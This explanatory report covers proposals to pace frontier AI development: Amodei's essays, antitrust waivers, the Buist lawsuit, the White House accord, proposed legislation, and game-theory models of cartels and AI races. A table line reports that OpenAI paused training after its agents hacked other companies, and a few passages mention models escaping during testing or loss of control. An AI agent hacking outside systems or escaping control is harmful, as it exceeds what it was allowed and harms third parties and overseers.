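He also explained why he now supported slowing down, although he had seen little sense in the pause that others proposed in 2023. Models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior, so extra time would have achieved little. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. This depends on companies spending the time on safety, and a limit on the pace of progress would not by itself make them do so.

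Amodei's plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading developer gives an outside team, such as the testing organization METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team checks whether the company follows its safety practices and reports incidents. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
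3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The antitrust waiver concerns the second step, because a joint limit on progress would be close to an agreed pause. Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Members of a cartel also restrain themselves without sacrificing commercial advantage, so an official considering a waiver would need a way to tell whether the companies were using the time for safety work or just competing less.

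### The rivals agree and the administration objects

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, all agreed with Amodei within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). Supporting a slowdown in principle did not require them to delay a model, but it made it harder for any of them to argue later that only Anthropic wanted to slow down.

Trent thinks the essay was self-serving, and describes slowing the frontier as a policy that "functions like a moat", a barrier that protects a leading company from competitors. He notes that the essay came days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that colleagues believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He sees the warnings as marketing, but they fit genuine alarm inside the company at least as well, since the researcher gave up a job there.

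Law360 reported that the administration used the same metaphor, calling the exemption request "moat-digging". In August, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driver's licenses and are known for long waits. Kahn replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

Whether a slowdown would protect the leading developers from competition depends on its terms. If only they had to slow down, smaller companies could catch up, much as South Korean chipmakers gained from Japan's production cuts. A limit that applied to everyone could keep the existing ranking in place. Expensive tests and licenses would be hardest on small companies, which have fewer sales to spread the cost over. The administration's charge is therefore reasonable as a warning about badly designed rules, but it doesn't show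 that every joint limit would protect the leaders.

Antitrust specialists had doubts about a waiver too. Most of those on a panel consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce preferred official guidance to an exemption, though guidance could not block private lawsuits over a slowdown. The panel was chosen by a business lobby and may not represent the whole profession, and antitrust specialists may see the harms of reduced competition more readily than the dangers of AI. Still, some of them were willing to allow a good deal of safety cooperation, so indifference to safety does not explain their doubts about a waiver.

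### *Buist v. Anthropic*

In the September lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, the four consumers rely on the companies' public statements as evidence of an agreement.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Interstate Circuit* (1939) gives this argument some support. A theater operator had sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking each to restrict cheap showings of its films, and each distributor could see that the other seven had received it. The Court held that competitors can form an illegal conspiracy by accepting an invitation to join a common plan, even if they don't discuss it with one another first. An essay proposing industry-wide limits, followed within hours by approval from three rivals, looks somewhat similar.

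But the film distributors went on to impose the restrictions. The consumers suing the AI companies need to show that the companies committed to a plan, since competitors are free to say that a slowdown would be desirable. Amodei's statement that some coordination would need government support suggests that he did not think the companies had a deal. OpenAI's two-week pause does not help the consumers much either, because it came before the essay and followed a security failure at OpenAI.

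In *Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible before a case can go forward. Similar behavior by competitors is not enough if each could have had its own reasons. The *Noerr* decision protects the companies' requests for legislation or an exemption, but it would not protect a private deal they made while waiting for an answer.

The consumers would also have trouble proving harm. A customer of a price-fixing cartel can compare the price they paid with what it would have been under competition, but someone deprived of a better AI model has to show what that model would have done and when it would have been released. That is easier to show for a finished model that a company held back than for one it never trained.

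The suit could discourage cooperation even if the consumers lose. If Anthropic delayed a model and OpenAI then delayed one of its own, a plaintiff could present this as evidence of a pact, even though a safety advocate would welcome it as a sign that restraint was spreading. Companies therefore have a legal reason not to publicly tie their delays to a rival's, but a conditional promise to slow down works only if others can see that the conditions have been met.

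### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies at the White House meeting. The accord thus included a company, xAI (now also called SpaceXAI), that does not belong to the industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum.

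The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal monitoring, outside audits and scrutiny by their boards. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said the public needed to be confident that the technology worked as intended. Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. The White House, however, was considering whether to give it legal force.

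Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This is harsh, since the agreement includes outside audits, but it is accurate about the pace of development. A company can monitor its models, hire auditors and report to its board while training new models as fast as before.

These commitments do not need an antitrust exemption because each company can carry them out alone. The accord also does not protect the companies from antitrust liability if they privately agree to slow down, just as officials' approval did not protect the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*.

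Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. An ordinary audit is usually less demanding because an auditor may examine records after the fact, while an embedded evaluator can watch a company train a model and ask questions as problems arise. If the White House makes the accord binding, how much access it requires will matter more than the number of layers.

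### Should the companies set the pace?

Some of the sharpest criticism of Amodei came from people who agree that AI needs regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump foolish for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the solution.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) likewise accepts that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race. It had just had two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to go public, with talk of a potential market of $30 trillion. In a companion newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale, which took place on November 19.

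Karpf is right that investors will press Anthropic to grow, and that a leader can benefit if everyone stops where they are. But this doesn't explain why Altman, whose company was behind by Karpf's account, also supported the proposal. OpenAI might prefer a slower race because it fears falling further behind or because it shares the concern about safety. Either way, the support of several rivals makes it less likely that the plan was simply meant to protect Anthropic. These companies could still all benefit at the expense of those that have not yet entered the market.

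Karpf's criticism of the evaluators is stronger. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf answers that banks listen to their supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. A team that Anthropic invites in can find and report a broken promise, but it cannot fine the company or stop a training run. Anthropic could also end the arrangement if it dislikes the team's findings.

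Evaluators would still be useful without those powers. A rival willing to slow down needs to know whether Anthropic is really slowing down, and a credible outside team could tell the rival without revealing Anthropic's technical secrets. Penalties for breaking an agreement would have to come from a government or a contract.

Hanley and Rao called the exemption request a ruse but also proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington offers better leadership, so they object to the exemption more than to companies talking about safety. Their suspicion has some basis in the history of export associations. The few that became real cartels were mostly in concentrated industries, and only a handful of companies can build the most advanced AI. But antitrust law already treats an agreed slowdown so harshly that a company that sincerely wanted one would need an exemption too, so the request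 alone is not enough to judge a company's sincerity. The terms the companies would accept, such as public notice, an end date and a regulator's veto, would be better evidence.

### From a waiver to legislation

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which describes the second step of his plan somewhat differently. In September, companies were to coordinate with government support, while in November he wrote of democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace. Most of the essay concerns legislation and what Anthropic had done voluntarily.

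*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) sets out the five principles that Anthropic's CEO proposed for a law.

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
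- **Embedded evaluators.** All frontier developers would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help improve later ones.
- **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast AI advances across the industry.

None of these requires developers to make promises to one another, so a law imposing them would largely remove the need for a waiver. It would also bind companies that refused to cooperate. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one defector could endanger the public even if every other company behaved safely. His critics had been making a similar argument since September.

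The power to block training would be new and broad. Amodei wanted the government to follow a well-defined administrative process in using it, to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Anthropic had good reason to ask for this because the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to take the company's two best models off the market.

One of the speed limits is a waiting period. Amodei suggested perhaps 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic had adopted 14 days for its own models. If a company produces a new model every six months and cannot start work on the next until the wait is over, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 8 percent and a 90-day wait by about half. The real effect would probably be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. A regulator would also have to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable than the last,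 or a company could avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements.

The fifth principle is harder to turn into a rule. CoCom could list the number of axes on a milling machine, and chipmakers could estimate how much gas they released, but the rate of AI progress has no agreed unit. A limit on the computing power used in training would be easier to check, although companies could still advance through better methods.

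### What the companies have actually done

Anthropic also delayed training its next model from November until January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and its security against theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and more than 100 employees were moving to safety work.

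If the American lead over China is four to eight months, six weeks is about a sixth to a third of it. But Anthropic delayed the start of training, so it might make up some of the time before release. The delay is evidence that a leading company will give up some speed without a binding promise from its rivals, but it does not show how long Anthropic would wait if a competitor was about to overtake it.

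| Measure | Who | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in training | OpenAI | Completed in the summer, after its agents hacked other companies |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Work with them has begun |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps improve later ones | Anthropic | Adopted |
| Delay in training the next model | Anthropic | Under way until at least January |
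| Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Companies in the White House accord | Promised, but not legally binding |
| Joint limit on the pace of AI | Leading developers | Proposed |
| Antitrust waiver | Congress and regulators | Requested; the administration objects |
| Law based on the five principles | Congress | Proposed |

Companies have carried out only measures that a single company can take alone, and most of these are Anthropic's. This fits both the antitrust risks and how companies ordinarily behave in a race, where they accept small delays but avoid large ones that rivals might not match.

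Amodei argues that such steps can spread through what he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could plausibly spread the use of evaluators or better tests, which might help a company hire without slowing it much, but it seems less likely to spread long delays.

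He concedes that the strategy works best for a leading company, and that staying ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade-off, because Anthropic encourages others to race both toward superintelligence and toward safety standards he finds badly inadequate. If he is right about the standards, having more companies imitate Anthropic would not be enough.

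Amodei also still opposes pausing AI development, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic had said earlier in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The two positions don't conflict as long as other developers haven't met that condition, but the November essay makes a pause look very unlikely. Amodei preferred to deal with China through talks and stricter controls on chips, remote computing and distillation. He welcomed the White House's September steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

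### The reaction in Washington

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails. *AI leaders beg*, a December Axios article, reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

Two parts of the essay count against that charge. Amodei wrote that a federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had complied with the law. A company trying to use regulation to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite on both points, and leading developers had earlier asked for a single federal standard. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with Amodei on both points, despite his doubts about Anthropic's strategy. Sacks could still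 be right that mandatory testing would favor companies that can afford it, so Congress would need to limit the heaviest requirements to the most capable models.

The legislation's prospects improved when Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said AI would be a top priority. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that some Republicans might cooperate after seeing the consequences of inaction. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expected the administration to veto anything Congress passed, and thought a bipartisan majority large enough to override the veto was possible but unlikely.

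## Would coordination slow the AI race or harden it?

Economists have studied agreements among rivals for decades, mostly to help governments break up price cartels. Their theory also helps predict whether AI developers would keep an agreement to slow down. Developers might keep it if each could quickly detect cheating and no outsider was about to overtake them. But an agreement that covered only some areas of competition could make developers compete harder in the others, and the body that managed it could end up protecting its members.

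### When restraint pays

Suppose two developers compete over many periods. In each period, a developer earns C if both hold back and N if both race. If it cheats by racing while its rival holds back, it earns D, which is more than C. Each developer values a dollar of profit next period at d dollars now.

If both hold back forever, each earns C + dC + d²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − d). A developer that cheats earns D once. Its rival then stops holding back, and both earn N from then on, so the cheater's total is D + dN/(1 − d). Holding back pays at least as well as cheating when

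d ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

If C is 10, D is 18 and N is 6, a developer holds back only if its d is at least 8/12, or about 0.67. With a d of 0.9, it expects 100 from holding back and 72 from cheating, so it holds back. With a d of 0.5, it expects 20 from holding back and 24 from cheating, so it cheats.

Slow detection makes restraint harder, as Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) explain in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission. If a developer can profit from cheating for two periods before its rival reacts, restraint requires d² to be at least 0.67, so d must be at least about 0.82. Outsiders also make restraint harder. If an outsider has a chance ρ in each period of driving both developers out of business, the effective weight the developers place on future profits falls from d to d(1 − ρ).

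| Periods before the rival reacts | Lowest d that supports restraint | Highest outsider risk per period if d is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 26 percent |
| 2 | 0.82 | 9 percent |
| 3 | 0.87 | 3 percent |
| 4 | 0.904 | Restraint fails even without outsiders |

If a period is three months, a d of 0.9 means a dollar a year from now is worth about 66 cents today. Most companies are more patient than that about money. An AI developer might still have a low d if it expects someone to win the contest soon, because it then has little future cooperation to lose.

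More members also make an agreement harder to keep. In Ivaldi and colleagues' basic price cartel, a cheater briefly takes the whole market, and the required d for n firms is 1 − 1/n, or 0.5 for two firms and 0.8 for five, roughly the number of leading AI developers. Their report concludes that innovation makes price agreements less stable, because a company with a breakthrough has little to fear from its rivals. A slowdown would reduce that problem among its members but not among outsiders.

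### Catching a secret cheater

A developer can respond to cheating only if it detects it. Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) starts from the rule that "all agreements whose violation would be profitable to the violator must be enforced" and treats enforcement mainly as a problem of information. A seller that secretly cuts its price will deny it, so the other parties to the agreement have to infer the cut from the customers they lose. This is unreliable because customers also leave for other reasons.

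*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a game with a die that may be loaded. A player who expects to lose 15 of 50 rounds by chance can't conclude much from losing 20. Losing 400 of 1,000 is much better evidence of cheating.

Stigler also calculated how the odds of discovery grow with the number of secret discounts. If each discount has a 1 percent chance of being discovered by a rival, a seller that gives 100 of them has a 63 percent chance of exposure. With 1,000 discounts, exposure is almost certain.

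By this reasoning, developers would easily catch a rival that released a forbidden model to millions of users, but they could miss a model that only a few employees had seen. A large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide, but a better training method may need neither. If a rival's next model is surprisingly good, the other developers may not know whether the rival cheated or made a lucky discovery.

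Price cartels can tolerate some doubt of this kind. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a model in which members who suddenly lose their sales start a price war for a fixed time, then return to the high price. Bad luck sometimes sets off a price war when nobody has cheated, but without the threat of one, everyone would cheat. AI developers could not return to their starting point so easily after a short race, because they would keep the models they had built.

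Stigler expected cartels with weak enforcement to set prices only slightly above the competitive level, so that members had little to gain by cheating. For AI developers, the equivalent would be a short delay or a mild limit. Stigler thought the ideal way to enforce a cartel was to fix market shares and inspect output, unless inspection was costly or ineffective. Legal cartels often used this method, but illegal ones avoided it because it left records. Government backing would therefore let AI developers use a method that is dangerous for a private pact.

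### Agreeing on one thing and racing on another

Companies that agree on one thing often keep competing on others, which economists call semicollusion. *Semicollusion* (Steen and Sørgard, 2009), a survey of the subject, gives the example of firms that fix prices but compete on advertising. The agreement can intensify the remaining competition, because a high agreed price makes each extra customer more valuable.

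Norwegian cement makers had a price cartel but kept building capacity. *Semicollusion in the Norwegian cement market* (1999) tested a model of this behavior on data from 1927 to 1982 and found that it best explained the rapid growth in capacity and exports between 1956 and 1967, late in the cartel's life.

The race in investment does not necessarily destroy the agreement on price. In *Capital investments and price agreements in semicollusive markets*, Fershtman and Muller (1986) found that, under certain assumptions, a stable agreement was the only possible outcome. But the race can use up the cartel's gains, the possibility that gives Fershtman and Gandal's *Disadvantageous semicollusion* (1994) its title. The effects are harder to predict when companies compete in research and learn from one another's results. In *Advantageous Semi-Collusion*, Brod and Shivakumar (1999) show that a production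 cartel can then leave both companies and customers better off, or both worse off.

Suppose AI developers agreed to release new models only once a year. Each release would matter more, so each developer might spend more on chips and researchers to have the best model ready by the release date. The public would see fewer new models, while the companies' internal models improved at least as fast as before. The agreement would still reduce dangers that come from public use, such as help with cyberattacks, but it would do little about a model that escapes during testing or speeds up the company's own research.

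A limit on computing power would similarly push developers toward better training methods. To slow the race itself, an agreement would have to cover what companies train and use internally, which is the hardest for rivals to see.

### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of n teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

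A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The three researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. If the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that number is 1 or more. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where μ is 2, which means skill can affect the score twice as much as safety.

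| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if teams know nobody's skill | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 percent | 19 percent | 23 percent |
| 2 | 1 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20 percent | 44 percent | 45 percent |
| 5 | 1 | 60 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |

More enmity between teams raises the risk in all these cases. More teams raise it too, although they can lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favor merging teams and building trust between them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds profit-sharing to the model. A team that will receive part of the winner's profits loses less by coming second, so it has less reason to cut corners on safety.

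The harm from information is more surprising. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 gives the leader only a 30 percent chance of avoiding disaster. A team cuts corners when it knows a rival is close, and it can't make that adjustment without knowing how close its rivals are.

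This is a weak argument against letting outsiders inspect AI companies, because the teams in the model choose only once and so can't use what they learn to catch a cheater and respond. But it does suggest that inspectors should tell rivals whether a company is keeping to its limits without revealing more than necessary about how good its AI models are.

### Does shared danger hold developers back?

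Some models, such as the one in *To regulate or not* (2019), assume that a careless developer harms only itself. Safe developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly, while those that ignore safety bear the risk themselves. A disaster that ruins every company changes the incentives. Suppose that in the earlier example each period of racing or cheating carries a 20 percent chance of ending both developers' profits for good. The lowest d that supports restraint falls from 0.67 to about 0.56, because a cheater can now expect less future profit.

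Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied this effect in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, after Amodei's September essay. In their model, two firms each choose a speed of AI development from 0 to 1, which they can change at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster. Each firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own progress and falls by β for each unit of its rival's.

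In the simplest version, the disaster rate is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. The firms cannot sustain a safe pace if this rate is below (1 − g)(α − β). They can if it is above (1 − g)α, and racing forever is then no longer an equilibrium. Either outcome can last if the rate is between these cutoffs, which are 0.5 and 1 when α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half.

An agreement would probably help most in the middle range, where two firms facing the same danger may race or hold back depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster safety research lowers both ends of that range, which makes restraint easier.

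Fudenberg and Koh also let firms hide their internal models for a time. If g is one half, a firm that secretly races for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. In part of the middle range, firms stay restrained only if this delay is short enough. Embedded evaluators could shorten it by reporting on models before their release.

Faster detection does not always help, though. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models firms that can only stop permanently, each of which suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, stopping becomes safe again. The paper quotes Amodei saying at Davos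 in January 2026 that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement", although he and Hassabis both said they would prefer a joint slowdown.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier result. Suppose a company would lose 100 in a disaster no matter who caused it. When the company compares being first with being second, the 100 is on both sides and cancels out, leaving only the prize for winning. The company therefore races however large the disaster would be.

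That argument works if the rival would create the same danger anyway, but not if one company's restraint lowers the danger or leads its rival to slow down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm can lower the danger by pausing, at least until its rival catches up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a rival's behavior may not be fixed. The forum essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* argues that shared danger changes the payoffs.

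Some experimental evidence suggests that rivals respond to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Players' unsafe choices depended on early habits, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind, as well as their appetite for risk. The players had far less at stake than an AI company does, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size.

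In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms put more of their resources into speed and less into safety as the number of competitors grows. Above a certain number, they race even though each expects the technology to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a company would suffer from a disaster whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

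### The case for a state-backed body

A government can inspect things that rivals would never show one another. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) points out that violations of an agreement are easier to observe because there are so few labs, but that each deal is still costly to arrange and verify. Five developers would need ten deals to cover every pair, while a single body could inspect all five on the same terms.

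But inspection has limits. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that companies can copy AI models and train them covertly, and that nobody may know which abilities are dangerous until a model has them. Inspectors with access to staff and computing records would catch some of this, but probably not a clever new training method that a few researchers kept to themselves.

State backing could also give legal protection to developers who make the conditional promises that restraint depends on in the repeated game. A law that bound every developer would make those promises unnecessary.

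The government could also punish cheating directly. In the earlier example, a penalty of 5 would cut the profit from cheating from 18 to 13 and lower the required d from 0.67 to 0.43. A penalty of 8 would remove the temptation to cheat. Penalties are a strong argument for state involvement because they help even if developers are impatient. But they work only if the government can detect cheating and is willing to punish a company it may regard as a national champion.

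Supporters can add that the companies share an interest in avoiding disaster, so a coordinating body would help them do what they already want. But how much they want restraint depends on how dangerous they think AI is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is impossible when the risk is low, and companies that mistakenly believed the risk was low would behave in much the same way. A body that relied on their goodwill would therefore be weakest when they underestimated the danger.

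### The case that it would entrench the race

A coordinating body created out of fear of China would find it hard to recommend a delay that might help China. If the body instead helped its members develop AI faster, China would have more reason to speed up.

Repeated contact between countries may not calm them either. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China as choosing between cooperation and sabotage. Both choose sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Adding repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike to the model makes the rivalry worse. *The Tragedy of Productivity* warns that leaders may also treat falling behind as a certain loss and a disaster as only a possible one.

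*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a reason for more hope. In its model, a country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, so W measures how much winning matters. The paper assumes a safety level of 0.85 for a country that races and 1 for one that stops. Suppose these levels are the chances of avoiding a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. If two equal countries have both stopped, one of them would gain from racing only if W was more than 0.3, even if racing made its victory certain. Governments that expected a loser to do fairly well would therefore have a selfish reason to stop, though many officials seem to think the stakes are much higher.

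Barriers to entry help a slowdown last, but they also benefit the companies taking part. If entry is easy, outsiders can profit from the members' restraint, as South Korean chipmakers did in the 1980s. High barriers make this harder, but members may then use their position against everyone else, as RCA did with its patents. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare, but their model is about speed and safety, and a real merger could also raise prices and concentrate political power.

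The body could reduce this conflict by exempting less capable models and admitting newcomers on equal terms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see merit in a cautious public AI project, which could encourage private companies to slow down without protecting them from competition.

The companies might also capture the body, since it would need their technical knowledge and would probably hire their former employees. This fear was behind the "moat" charge in 2026. Bueno de Mesquita offers an innocent explanation for companies' calls for regulation, that common rules relieve the pressure to cut corners. Whatever the companies' motives, the safeguard is to deny them control over who may enter and when the limits end.

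The entrenchment argument is very strong against a body that the leading companies run and that controls only release dates. The companies would still race internally, and they could use the body against newcomers. The argument is much weaker against a public regulator that can inspect internal models, punish violations and let new companies in.

### Where the models don't fit AI

The repeated game assumes that a cheater and its victim return to an equal contest. An AI developer that cheats might keep its lead, especially if it uses its better model to build the next one. If the cheater in the earlier example earns 9 in each later period instead of 6, the required d rises from 0.67 to 0.89. If it earns 10 or more, no amount of patience will prevent cheating.

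Ivaldi and colleagues describe similar problems in ordinary industries. A company that builds a large factory that will last for decades can leave its rivals with no choice but to accept it. If customers all want to use the same product, a brief price cut can permanently tip the market in one company's favor. Inspectors would then have to stop a violation in progress, because punishing the company afterward might come too late.

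Many of the models also assume that companies are equal, but a company with lower costs or a better product has less to fear from retaliation. A leading AI developer might lose little if an agreement collapsed, while a struggling one might risk breaking it. Ivaldi and colleagues show that a cartel can sometimes stop such members from breaking the agreement by giving them a larger market share. Giving an AI developer a looser safety limit for the same reason would defeat the purpose of a safety agreement.

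In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, safety knowledge grows at the same rate whatever the firms do. In reality, a slowdown could speed up safety research by moving researchers into it, or delay it if researchers need more advanced models to study. The firms in the model also know how the risk of disaster grows, while real developers disagree widely about this. A developer that thinks its rivals are exaggerating the danger will see less reason to slow down.

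The companies modeled in these two papers by Fudenberg and Koh care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. The public could lose far more than that, so a pace that satisfies every company could still be much too fast for everyone else. In *Racing to Ruin*, even a monopolist keeps developing until the added risk outweighs the added profit. The economists point out that companies that also cared about harm to society would find restraint easier.
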